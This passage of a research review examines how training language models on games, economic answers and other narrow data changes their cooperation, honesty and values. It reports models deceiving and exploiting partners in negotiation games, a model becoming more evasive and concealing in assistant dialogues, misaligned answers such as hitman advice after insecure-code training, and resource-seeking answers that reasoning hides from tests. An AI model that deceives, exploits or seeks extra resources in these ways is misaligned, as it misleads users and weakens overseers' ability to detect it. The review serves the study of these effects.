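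That makes pessimism an unlikely explanation for the later selfishness. Peysakhovich and Rand's participants learned to defect among partners who were also learning to defect, and they trusted people less afterwards. A model trained by taking points from a reliable cooperator has no such reason to expect others to defect. It may have learned instead that another player's losses have no consequences.

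### What the three tests can detect

Pessimism about the recipient's response can't explain a smaller gift in the dictator game, where the recipient has no move, but a change in how the model interprets the task can. The reward may have taught the model a habit of picking whichever option gives it the most points. A model that did this wherever it saw points would give nothing as a dictator, but it might be as considerate as before when a user asks how to divide the housework.

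Social value orientation is how much a person weighs someone else's outcome against their own. In the usual test, the person sees six lists, each with nine ways of dividing points between themselves and a stranger, and picks one division from each. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) includes these three lists in its prompts:

| First and last options (you, other) | Most points for you | What the opposite choice means |
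|---|---|---|
| (100, 50) to (50, 100) | (100, 50) | You give up 50 points so that the other gains 50 |
| (85, 15) to (100, 50) | (100, 50) | You give up 15 points to increase your lead from 50 to 70 |
| (50, 100) to (85, 85) | (85, 85) | You give up 35 points so that the other gains 15 |

The researcher averages the points kept and the points given over all six lists and converts them into an angle:

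angle = arctan((average given − 50) / (average kept − 50))

Someone who averages 80 points for each person scores 45°, while someone who averages 90 for themselves and 60 for the other person scores 14°. By convention, scores between about 22° and 57° count as prosocial, those between about −12° and 22° as individualistic, and those below about −12° as competitive.

The second list separates selfish people from competitive ones, who would both keep everything in a dictator game. Here the selfish choice is also the kindest, so only a competitive person would reject it. Rewarding a model for its own points should make it individualistic, because the reward doesn't depend on beating the other player. Jiao and colleagues report a shift in that direction.

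A model can also adopt an orientation from its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, the prompt states that the model made six choices and instructs it to act consistently with them in later tasks. Reinforcement learning might similarly teach a model which role to play when a task offers points, without changing how it treats people in general.

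The Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire resembles the training least of the three. Some of its 18 statements are about being special and deserving admiration, and others are about looking down on rivals and wanting them to fail. It has no points to win, so a habit of maximising points is a weaker explanation for a higher score. That explanation is still possible because answers are on a scale from 1 to 6, and a model that had merely learned to prefer large numbers would score high. Developers also train chat models to be modest about themselves, and further training of almost any kind could weaken that modesty and so raise the score.

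Jiao describes the project as research on "value generalization". A change in values would explain all three results, which counts in favour of that explanation. But without a matched control, it isn't clear that the selfish reward caused these results, since DeepSeekMath also became less cooperative after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone.

A useful control would be to train a second copy of the model on the same game with the same reward, but against an opponent that plays tit for tat. That copy should learn to cooperate for selfish reasons. If its gifts in the dictator game fell as much as the first copy's, the likely cause would be the pursuit of points. If they didn't fall, the first copy's drop probably came from practice in defecting against someone who cooperates.

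### Why the training favours defection

Piche and colleagues studied what happens when both players are learning. They trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with up to about 8 billion weights. Two copies of a model play ten rounds. A move's score is the total points the player earns from that round onwards, with each round counting 10% less than the one before. Training makes the higher-scoring moves more likely, and the updated model then plays itself again.

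Whether this strengthens cooperation depends on how strongly the partner reacts to your last move. Suppose your partner cooperates 90% of the time after you cooperate and 60% after you defect. Defecting now gains you 2 points if the partner is cooperating this round and 1 point if not. It also makes the partner 30 percentage points less likely to cooperate next round, and that cooperation would be worth 3 points to you if you cooperated too. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.3 × 3 = 0.81 points, so defecting scores higher, and training makes it more likely. Against strict tit for tat, the expected loss would be 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points, so cooperating would score higher.

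A model that is friendly but slow to retaliate is therefore easy to train out of cooperation. As both copies defect more, each has less cooperation to lose by defecting, and once both always defect, a lone cooperative move earns 0 instead of 1. The calculation also treats the partner's current behaviour as fixed, even though each update makes the partner, another copy of the same model, more likely to defect as well.

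In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models began with average scores above 1 point per round, the score for mutual defection, and drifted down towards it. The known final round doesn't seem to explain the drift, because Piche and colleagues found no difference between training with games of fixed and of random length. The starting scores do not by themselves show that the models began as cooperators, because two players who chose at random would average 2.25.

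In the other two games, the players divide things that they value differently. In one, they divide hats, books and balls, each worth 1 or 10 points to a player. The models learned to ask for as much as possible of everything, including items worth little to them.

In the other game, called Trust-and-Split, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Ten coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. The players exchange messages, and then each proposes how many coins to take. Over many rounds, both do best if they tell the truth and let the player with the winning hand take all the coins. The trained models told the truth about their hands, but then each tried to take all the coins.

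These models averaged 27.5 out of a possible 50 points per round when they played Trust-and-Split with each other. Models trained with the same algorithm on the two players' combined points averaged 49.9. Only the reward differed, so this is good evidence that rewarding a model for its own points causes greedy play in the game it was trained on.

It is less clear how much cooperation the training removed. In the two division games, the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play, so there was little cooperation to remove. The Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before they collapsed.

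Piche and colleagues tested their models only in these three games. Their disguised version of the prisoner's dilemma makes it less likely that the models were reciting a textbook, but it doesn't show whether the models are also greedy outside the games.

### What the partner teaches

Piche and colleagues also trained a Qwen model against a much larger one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights they kept fixed. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit the larger model in Trust-and-Split. It sometimes wrote that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to it, then asked the larger model to claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly, complied. This result is an average over three runs, and a single run against OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano ended similarly.

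The Qwen model received the same kind of reward here as in the games against its own copy, where it had been honest about its hand. It probably lied here because lying gains a lot against a partner who believes the lie and backs down, but nothing against one who claims every coin regardless.

The partner can also push a selfish learner towards cooperation. To get such a partner, Piche and colleagues adapted a training method called Advantage Alignment. An "advantage" is how much better a player does after a move than it does on average. Ordinary training strengthens a move according to the player's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, which strengthens moves that help the partner when the player has been doing well, and moves that hurt the partner when it has been doing badly:

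credit for a move = *A* + *β* × *γ* × *B* × *P*

*A* is the player's own advantage from the move, and *B* is the partner's. *P* is the sum of the player's advantages from earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most. *β* sets the strength of the extra term, and *γ* is the discount on later rounds. For the prisoner's dilemma, Piche and colleagues set *β* to 0.5 and *γ* to 0.9.

Suppose a cooperative move leaves you 2 points worse off than average and your partner 3 points better off. If your recent advantages add up to +2, the credit is −2 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 2 = +0.7, so training makes cooperation more likely. If they add up to −2, the credit is −4.7, so training makes it less likely. The result resembles tit for tat, although nobody programs that rule into the model.

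With the extra term, Qwen models averaged 2.96 points per round against themselves in the prisoner's dilemma, where steady cooperation gives 3. Without it, and with the rest of the training unchanged, they averaged 1.0. In Trust-and-Split they cooperated less fully than the models trained on combined points, but lost much less to a greedy partner:

| Partner in Trust-and-Split | Score of model trained on combined points | Score of Advantage Alignment model |
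|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 49.9 | 41.6 |
| A model trained on its own points | 17.5 (partner 50.6) | 26.2 (partner 30.0) |

Piche and colleagues then trained a new model to maximize only its own score against a fixed Advantage Alignment model. The new model learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it more points. Rewarding a model for its own score therefore teaches it to defect against partners who tolerate defection or are increasingly defecting themselves, but not against every partner.

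The method is not yet reliable. About two in eight runs ended in greedy play anyway. When Piche and colleagues tried it on Olmo 3, a model from another family, all three runs broke down into malformed text.

It also doesn't necessarily give a model social preferences. In Trust-and-Split, the Advantage Alignment models took somewhat more than their share from partners who always cooperated, scoring 44.9 to the partners' 37.1. The extra term makes the model's help to a partner depend on how the game has been going for the model itself. A model trained this way might cooperate for a hundred rounds with someone who can retaliate and still give nothing as the dictator in a dictator game, which would be easy to test.

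### Rewards for moral behaviour

A trainer can also change the model's reward, for example by using the sum of both players' points. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation then gives a reward of 6, one-sided defection 5 and mutual defection 2. The model now gets a higher reward for cooperating whether its partner cooperates (6 rather than 5) or defects (5 rather than 2). Another option is to penalise a particular wrong, such as defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. The model can then still defect without penalty against a partner who defected.

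Researchers have fine-tuned a language model on moral rewards of this kind in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They found that the model could unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to other games with payoff tables.

The unlearning shows that a habit of defecting can be reversed, at least in the game where the model acquired it. It doesn't show that side effects elsewhere would disappear too. Suppose selfish training had also reduced a model's dictator gifts. Moral training in the prisoner's dilemma might restore the gifts, or it might only teach the model to cooperate in that one game. To find out which, a researcher would need to measure the gifts before the selfish training, after it, and again after the moral training.

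The transfer to other games is encouraging but modest. Two-player games with payoff tables look similar, so a model could learn to choose the mutually beneficial cell in all of them without changing how it deals with a difficult customer. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) study the question outside games by rewarding beneficial behaviour in realistic settings.

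### A test in ordinary conversation

These experiments give good reason to think that reward changes how a model plays the game it trains on. The evidence that it changes behavior elsewhere is weaker, and most of it comes from tasks that also involve dividing points. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks less like the training task, though their games are contests between teams and not social dilemmas. In one, Werewolves, two of six players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them and vote them out.

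The main model was Qwen3-4B, with about 4 billion weights. It first learned to imitate moves from games that stronger models had won. Then He and colleagues rewarded it for winning, sometimes as a member of the hidden team and sometimes as one of the players looking for them. Its win rate in the three training games rose from 57% after imitation to 81% after 180 rounds of updates.

Rewarding the model changed how it deceived other players when it was on the hidden team. After 240 rounds of updates, it accused players it knew to be innocent in 40% of its speeches, up from 22% after imitation training. Its statements of known falsehoods fell from 13% to 7%. He et al. point out that the record of the game can refute a false statement of fact but not an accusation.

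They then placed the model in dialogues where an assistant has an incentive to conceal negative information. The same shift appeared there:

| Share of dialogues | After imitation | After 240 rounds of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Outright lies | 47% | 31% |
| Partial lies, such as concealing or equivocating | 27% | 45% |

The share of truthful answers didn't change significantly, so the model was about as deceptive as before, but in ways that are harder to catch. Before any of this training, it lied outright in 62% of the dialogues, which means the imitation stage had already reduced outright lying by a similar amount.

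This is some of the better evidence that reward in a game can affect conversation outside it, but there is a competing explanation. By round 240 the model was overfitting, meaning it kept improving at the training games while getting worse at others. Its win rate in three games outside its training fell from 54% to 45% between rounds 180 and 240. Its speech also became formulaic, and a vague stock phrase can look like equivocation when it is given in answer to a direct question.

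The model's skill at deception also depended on its opponent. When it played on the hidden team, its win rate against the opponent it had trained with rose from 52% after imitation to 74% after 180 rounds. Its win rate against a model it had not trained with stayed at 37.5%. The players searching for the hidden team improved against both opponents. A habit of evasion may therefore carry over more easily than the ability to deceive successfully.

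He and colleagues rewarded the model for both honest and deceptive roles, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the deceptive ones caused the change. A closely matched control would be a copy rewarded only when it was searching for the hidden team. If that copy became equally evasive in the dialogues, practice at deceiving people would explain little of the change, and the cause would be the games' style of speech or the reinforcement learning itself.

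## Training a model on economics answers

Economics students read worked answers and get marks for producing correct ones. If an exam question describes a game, they don't receive the points a player would have won in it. Researchers can train a language model in much the same way, by having it imitate answers or by grading the answers it produces.

What the model learns may depend on whether the answers endorse self-interest, calculate with it, or only describe it. For example, a question might describe a shopkeeper whom a customer has overpaid by £10. An answer endorses self-interest if it argues that the shopkeeper is right to keep the money. It calculates with self-interest if it works out how likely the customer must be to notice and shop elsewhere before keeping the £10 would lose the shopkeeper money. It describes self-interest if it only reports how many shopkeepers keep the money.

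### Worked answers from a selfish player

The 400 answers that Lu and colleagues used to train the selfish copy of GPT-4o are calculations about the sequential prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, with payoffs of 90, 81, 38 and 34, the selfish player cooperates when it moves first and defects when it moves second.

The partly moral player, whose answers trained the other copy, handles this game in almost the same way. Half of its calculation, the moral half, assumes that the other player follows the same strategy. Suppose it is deciding whether to answer cooperation with cooperation:

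- Doing so costs 9 points (90 − 81), but only when it moves second, which happens half the time, and the first mover has cooperated, which it expects 33% of the time. The average cost is 0.5 × 0.33 × 9, or about 1.5 points.
- If both players answer cooperation with cooperation, each gets 81. If neither does, the first mover gets 34 and the second gets 90, an average of 62. Answering cooperation with cooperation is therefore worth 19 points in the moral half of the calculation.

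The moral player therefore cooperates when the other player has cooperated. Like the selfish player, it also cooperates when it moves first and defects after a defection. The two copies' worked answers to this game differ in one choice out of three, which makes the moral copy a close control.

Lu and colleagues then tested the models in the sequential prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game. Each game had six sets of payoffs, and each model played each set 50 times. The last column shows how 112 people played the same games in an earlier experiment by Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger.

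| | Original GPT-4o | GPT-4o told to be selfish | Selfish copy | Moral copy | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 97% | 66% | 100% | 98% | 30% |
| Answers cooperation with cooperation | 98% | 100% | 0% | 89% | 31% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 95% | 97% | 55% | 88% | 33% |
| Proposes an equal split | 96% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Accepts an unequal split | 92% | 95% | 56% | 49% | 91% |

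The effect was clearest in the game used for training. The selfish copy never cooperated in response to cooperation, while the original model nearly always did, even when told to be purely self-interested. The test allowed only 20 characters per answer, so no version could write out a calculation before choosing. Fine-tuning had changed the model's immediate answer in a way that the instruction did not.

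#### How much spread to the other games

The selfish copy returned money in 55% of trust games, compared with 95% for the original model and 88% for the moral copy. The moral copy was also fine-tuned but fell by only 7 points, so fine-tuning in itself probably explains only a small part of the selfish copy's drop. The effect of selfish training therefore spread to a game that the copy had not practised.

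But a purely selfish trustee returns nothing, and this copy returned money more often than people did. It returned money in 77% of the games in which keeping it earned 90 points and in only 33% of those in which keeping it earned 80, although a selfish player has more reason to keep the money when doing so earns more. Keeping the money left the other player with 10 points in the 90-point games and 20 in the 80-point games, so the copy's choices may still have depended partly on the other player's loss.

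The size of the effect also depends heavily on wording. In a version without what Lu and colleagues call identity cues, the selfish copy returned money 9% of the time and the moral copy 69%. They describe the influence of these cues as limited, but here removing them changed the selfish copy from more generous than people to nearly always selfish.

In the ultimatum game, selfish training made the model less selfish as a responder. Rejecting an offer left each player with 10 points, and even the worst offer was worth 15, so a selfish responder would always accept. The original model accepted the worst offer 54% of the time, the moral copy accepted it 2% of the time, and the selfish copy never did. Both copies changed in the same direction, so the cause is probably something their training had in common rather than the selfish reasoning.

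The selfish copy's equal splits are consistent with self-interest because it was pessimistic about whether responders would accept unequal ones. For example, it predicted that 32% of responders would accept an 80–20 split. If that were right, proposing this split would earn it 0.32 × 80 + 0.68 × 10 = 32.4 points on average, compared with 50 for an equal split. In fact, 88% of people accepted, so the unequal split would have earned 71.6 points on average.

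A simpler explanation is that the copy had learned to begin every answer with a 1. It made the cooperative first move every time in all three games. Given the beliefs in its training examples, a selfish first mover should have defected in five of the six prisoner's dilemmas. Lu and colleagues suggest that this habit came from their choice of examples, because cooperating was the right first move in many of them. In those examples, 1 stood for cooperating when moving first, and for the equal split in the ultimatum game. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that an option's place in a list can change how strongly a model prefers it, so a habit tied to position or format is plausible.

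Lu and colleagues also summarised each model's choices with a formula that includes "guilt", or how much value a player loses for each point it is ahead of the other player. The estimate was 0.61 for the original GPT-4o, 0.22 for the selfish copy and 0.24 for people. The selfish copy was trained on examples from a player with zero guilt. By this measure, the original model was unusually considerate, and selfish training made it about as considerate as the average person in the experiment.

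These estimates describe one selfish copy and one moral copy. Repeating the games 50 times shows how consistently each copy plays, but not whether a second copy trained on the same answers would behave the same way. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to take particular levels of financial risk, and its choices closely matched the targets. This is separate evidence that fine-tuning can install a chosen preference precisely, but they did not test whether the model also became more or less considerate of others.

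### Self-driving cars and price-setting

Lu and colleagues next asked the model to imagine being in a self-driving car with one other person when 20 pedestrians appear ahead. The car can swerve, which kills both passengers, or drive on, which kills the pedestrians. They then asked the model to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it would be to buy each of two cars, one programmed to save the most lives and one programmed to protect its passengers.

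| Willingness to buy | Original GPT-4o | Selfish copy | Moral copy | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving car, with a family member | 66 | 20 | 66 | 27 |
| Life-saving car, with a coworker | 71 | 88 | 67 | 37 |
| Protective car, with a family member | 14 | 0 | 7 | 46 |
| Protective car, with a coworker | 21 | 1 | 2 | 41 |

Lu and colleagues interpret the selfish copy's drop from 88 to 20 as self-interest responding to personal stakes. This is hard to accept because the buyer's own life is at risk in both cases. A purely selfish buyer would want the protective car whether the other passenger was a relative or a coworker. Yet the selfish copy was even less willing to buy it than the original model was.

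The copy may also have used the scale badly. The spread of its 200 answers about the life-saving car with a family member is what 160 answers of 0 and 40 of 100 would produce. The final answers in its training examples were all zeros and ones, so it may have learned to choose one extreme or the other.

In a pricing experiment, two copies of the same model sold similar products for 300 rounds. Each unit cost $1 to make. If each seller picks its best price for a single round given the other's price, both charge $1.47. If they set prices together as a monopolist would, both charge $1.93 and earn about 50% more. Cooperation between the sellers therefore hurts their customers, and a less cooperative model would be better for the public.

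| Average price in the last 20 rounds | Told to avoid undermining profits | Told that lower prices usually sell more |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | $1.84 | $1.53 |
| Selfish copies | $1.73 | $1.48 |
| Moral copies | $1.64 | $1.44 |

The selfish copies competed harder than the original model, but the moral copies competed harder still. Lu and colleagues consider the moral copies' low prices consistent with a preference for actions that everyone could take. But the moral training formula ignores customers and counts only the player's own payoff and what that payoff would be if the other player did the same. Two sellers who charge the same price earn most at the monopoly price, so the formula makes a moral seller charge more than a selfish one. With the experiment's demand equation, two moral sellers choosing prices for a single round would settle at about $1.71.

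The moral copies' prices therefore don't come from applying the preference they trained on. Each combination of pairing and instructions also had only three runs, so some of the differences between neighbouring rows, which range from 4 to 11 cents, may be due to chance.

### Safety tests

Lu and colleagues also report large gains on standard safety tests. Scores for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help, rose from 0.22 for GPT-4o to 0.84 for "the fine-tuned model". They don't specify whether this was the selfish or the moral copy. The gain would be surprising if it were the selfish one, and three of them, Chen, Hansen and Lu, credit the moral copy in a policy note, *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*.

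Chen and colleagues give no scores for the selfish copy, so the safety results are no evidence that selfish training is harmless. They aren't strong evidence for moral training either, because training on 400 selfish answers in the same format might have raised the scores just as much.

### A model graded on economics problems

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, came closer to reproducing a course. They started with a reasoning model of about 7 billion weights and collected 1,800 problems in 15 categories, including game theory, auctions, voting and common errors in decision-making. The model first learned to imitate 868 worked solutions by a stronger model. Then, in reinforcement learning, a program gave it 5 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one and more for an unreadable one. On 300 new problems, the model answered 145 correctly before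 training, 179 after imitation and 186 after reinforcement learning.

This reward is very different from the rewards for winning a social dilemma. A problem might ask what an investor called Alex should do in a negotiation, but the model is rewarded for giving the correct answer, not for Alex's profits. More than a third of the problems were about repeated games, with questions such as which punishments can sustain cooperation and when a long-term relationship gives both sides a reason to keep their word. A model could learn a good deal from these problems about how selfish players cooperate.

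Zhou and colleagues then had the model play ten unfamiliar games against itself, 20 times each, and counted how often the result was a Nash equilibrium. These are five of the games and the overall average:

| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Competition between two firms | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Stag hunt | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
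| Wait-go | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Hot-cold | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Average of all ten games | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The overall rise is probably real. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 17 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model learned principles of economic rationality that it could apply to new games.

#### Why more equilibrium play is not less generosity

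In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, so reaching equilibrium more often means cooperating less. In many other games, an equilibrium is good for both players.

Wait-go resembles two drivers meeting at a junction. Suppose a driver who goes alone gains 2 points, a driver who waits gets nothing, and both lose 4 if both go. If both make the same choice, either driver would do better by switching, so the equilibria without random choices have one driver going and the other waiting. When two copies of a model reach one of these equilibria more often, they crash less often and waste less time, and one of them has to give way each time.

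In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. The rise in the equilibrium rate from 0.50 to 0.60 could therefore mean that the copies learned to trust each other, to play safe, or to do some of both.

Wait-go and hot-cold account for about three quarters of the net gain across the ten games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rate rose from 0.95 to 1.00, or from 19 games to all 20. The model already defected almost every time before the training, so this test could not have detected a large loss of cooperation. In the competition between two firms, where equilibrium play normally earns the firms less than collusion would, the rate fell from three games in 20 to two.

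The results against another model, GPT-4o-mini, are a little more suggestive. Zhou and colleagues' model won 7 of 10 negotiations before training and 9 of 10 afterwards. It could have become greedier, but it could equally have become a better negotiator, and a difference of two wins could easily be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues did not run a dictator game before and after the training, which would have been a much better test of generosity. Nor did they run a trust game or a public goods game. They also did not train a copy of the model on equally difficult mathematics for comparison. DeepSeekMath contributed far less to the public good after being rewarded for correct mathematics, so a fall in gifts alone would not have shown that the economics was responsible.

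### Economics answers that take a side

The answers in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) come closest to endorsement. The researchers wrote 200 economics questions and had another company's model, Claude Opus 4, answer each in a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced version. On what governments should tax, for example, the right-leaning answer favours taxing consumption and warns against high rates on capital and top earners, while the left-leaning answer favours taxing wealth and capital gains. Both are dry and defensible, and neither mentions a party or politician.

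Graham and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set and then asked about unrelated subjects, such as criminal justice, medicine, the environment and holidays. GPT-4.1 also acted as the judge, scoring how far each answer leaned left or right on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1. The measure of change is

shift = average score of the fine-tuned copy − average score of the original model

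The shift is a copy's average score minus the original model's, and a negative shift is a move to the right. If the average on policing fell from 0.60 to 0.45, the shift would be −0.15. Averaged over the political and cultural topics, the shift was −0.186 after training on right-leaning economics answers and +0.168 after training on left-leaning ones. Answers to apolitical questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. The pattern was nearly the same with three other judges (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o) and with multiple-choice answers, which needed no judge.

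The copies even answered questions about physical directions differently, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. The original model chose right, clockwise or similar options 47% of the time, the right-trained copies 54% or 55%, and the left-trained copies between 39% and 42%. This suggests that the copies had connected the economics answers with the word "right" or "left", and that some of the training's effect on other topics comes from associations between words rather than a change in values.

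#### The balanced copy and the comparison with prompting

The copy trained on balanced answers also ended up to the right of the original model. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual answers. Another possibility is that OpenAI's assistant training had made the original model lean left, and that fine-tuning on any dry, academic text would have weakened that lean. Either way, comparisons with the original model exaggerate the effect of the right-leaning content and understate the effect of the left-leaning content.

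To find out what fine-tuning adds beyond seeing example answers, Graham and colleagues put five of the training questions and answers into the original model's prompt. This produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did on new economics questions, but much less of it on other subjects, especially with the right-leaning answers.

The effect also appeared with training data that a company might use. Graham and colleagues wrote 62 practical questions about topics such as investment portfolios, revenue forecasts and pricing, again with answers that leaned right or left. Training on these produced shifts of −0.135 and +0.131, about three quarters as large as those from the academic answers. Training on 50 pieces of left-leaning workplace advice also moved the model left, by 0.152, so the effect is not limited to economics.

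The effect was smaller in other conditions. A Google model with 12 billion weights shifted by −0.04 and +0.09. When Graham and colleagues mixed the right-leaning answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, only two of ten subject areas still showed a significant shift. The left-leaning mixture kept about half its effect and still shifted all ten areas.

#### Whether the study bears on cooperation

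The main tests don't require the model to share anything, keep a promise or make a sacrifice for someone else. They measure ideology, and a person can oppose a wealth tax while giving generously to charity. The judges who attended an economics course also illustrate the difference between ideology and selfishness, since they gained nothing by imposing harsher sentences.

The most worrying results are the extreme answers, which include claims about race and intelligence from right-trained copies and arguments for political violence from left-trained ones. These are evidence of harm, but they are only indirectly related to selfishness, and ideology may not be their only cause. On questions designed to draw out extreme left-wing views, the copy trained on right-leaning academic answers scored 0.31 for extremity, compared with 0.11 for the original model and 0.37 for the left-trained copy. Fine-tuning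 seems to have made the model more prone to extreme answers in general, as well as shifting its politics.

The study does show that training a model on a few hundred polite, accurate answers about one subject can change its opinions on many others. Graham and colleagues think the model infers what kind of person would write such answers and then answers other questions as that person would. If they are right, training a model on answers that approve of selfishness might make it respond as a selfish person would.

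### Endorsing, calculating and describing

Endorsement would plausibly spread further than calculation, because a model can apply an attitude to almost any subject but can use a calculation only where there is something to calculate. The results loosely fit this idea, since the opinionated answers changed views on distant subjects and the calculations mainly changed how models played games. But this is partly because of what the researchers chose to test. Graham and colleagues looked for changes in opinion across many subjects and gave the model no games with payoffs, while Zhou and colleagues looked only at games and economics problems.

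It also matters whose interests the model is calculating for. Zhou and colleagues' model worked out what Alex should do, as an accountant might for a client. Lu and colleagues' selfish examples began by giving the model the goal of maximising its own payoff, and continued in the first person. This is closer to practising a role, and could teach the model to prefer selfish choices as well as how to work them out.

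On the other hand, a model that sees this goal in every selfish example might learn to be selfish only when somebody gives it the goal. The game results can't rule this out, because the model was also told to maximise its points in the games. The selfish copy had no such instruction when it answered the questions about cars, and it didn't behave like a selfish buyer.

None of these experiments trained a model purely on descriptions of selfish behaviour. The balanced economics answers come closest, but they evaluate policies rather than describe what people do. Ifcher and Zarghamee found that a lesson on selfish play made students less generous, but a lesson on how people actually play did not. Girardi and colleagues found that course content had no effect on students over a semester. Because both studies tested students, they don't show what happens when training changes a model's weights.

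Researchers could test this distinction by writing three answers to each of a few hundred questions, one that endorses self-interest, one that uses it in a calculation and one that describes it. They would train a separate copy of the same model on each set of answers, and a fourth copy on mathematics of similar length and difficulty as a control. The tests would need to include a dictator game and some everyday conflicts of interest, without any instruction to maximise points. If only the copy trained on endorsements became less generous, developers could keep the game theory exercises in their training data and focus on the commentary around them. If the copy trained on calculations also became less generous, developers would need to address the exercises too.

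## Other narrow training that changes behaviour widely

Few researchers have trained models on selfish play, but many have trained them on other narrow subjects and looked for wider effects. Some of this training changed a model's behaviour on almost every topic, while very similar training changed little. Comparing these cases helps predict when the effects of training on selfish play would spread.

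The best-known example is training on insecure code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of questions unrelated to programming, up from zero. For example, it told a user who was tired of their husband to consider hiring a hitman. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

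These rates come from only eight questions, which the researchers selected, and GPT-4o judged the answers. They are good evidence that the effect exists, but they don't reliably show how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

### The same code for an educational purpose

Betley and colleagues also trained a copy on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class about security. This copy didn't become broadly misaligned, and neither did a copy trained on secure code. The researchers attribute this to the intention the answers seem to express. Giving someone flawed code suggests malice if they trust you to write good code, but not if they asked for the flaws to use in teaching.

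A game theory exercise resembles the educational version because it asks what a self-interested player would do, so a model that says "defect" is answering the question asked. On this evidence, training on such exercises should have little effect on how a model treats people in general. Advising a shopkeeper to keep a customer's overpayment, when the shopkeeper only asked what to do, is closer to the insecure code.

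The educational training did have some effect, however. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the same educational data and got almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they reworded the questions to resemble the training requests, with phrases such as "I'm preparing materials for my class", the model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. In one answer about gender roles, it said that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording, so the insecure code was responsible. The effect hardly appeared in GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time.

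For textbook material, the equivalent would be a model that treats people normally in conversation but becomes selfish when a prompt looks like coursework. Its selfishness might extend beyond the answers the coursework requires, since the misaligned answers in the educational test went well beyond insecure code. It could also appear in real negotiations if a company gave a negotiating agent a prompt with numbered options and payoffs, which would look much like an exercise.

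A similar experiment with selfish play would train three copies of a model on the same defections but with different prompts. The first copy's prompts would ask for the choice that earns the player most, the second's would only describe the game, and the third's would ask the model to look after both players. If only the third copy became selfish elsewhere, the cause would probably be training to go against the request rather than training to defect.

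### Risky advice and the pursuit of resources

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured something closer to selfishness. Kaplan trained copies of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on answers to 6,000 financial questions. Some copies learned from risky advice and others, as a matched control, from prudent advice of similar length and tone.

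Kaplan then asked each copy 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether it would take more resources, access or independence than its task needed. An answer counted as aligned only if the copy clearly declined. The share of aligned answers was lower after training on risky advice than after training on prudent advice, by 41 percentage points in Llama and by 6 points in Qwen, which reasoned before answering. The Qwen result is marginal, and is no longer statistically clear without replies based on a misreading of the question.

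This measure of self-interest covers seeking resources but not sharing them. A model could turn down extra computing power and still keep all the money in a dictator game, or it could want more computing power to do its job better and still share money equally. The Llama result therefore doesn't show that training on risky advice makes a model less cooperative.

The effect also isn't specific to money. Training Llama on harmful medical advice reduced its aligned answers by 31 points compared with training it on correct advice. The medical and financial examples both gave bad advice to someone who wanted help, as in the insecure code experiment. The model gained nothing for itself in either set, so the rise in self-interest is more likely to be part of a general turn towards bad behaviour than something the model learned about economics.

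#### How reasoning can hide the change

Kaplan trained copies of Qwen on medical answers, varying the proportion that were harmful, and tested each copy with reasoning on and off. The table shows how far the share of aligned answers fell below that of a copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | 5 points |
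| 50% | 1 point | 15 points |
| 75% | 1 point | 30 points |
| 100% | 12 points | 43 points |

The 75% copy would have passed a test with reasoning on, despite the large change in its weights. A few sentences of reasoning hid most of that change. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so the model doesn't seem to have planned something bad and then concealed it. Reasoning may have had this effect because the training examples contained none, and so mainly changed how the model answers directly.

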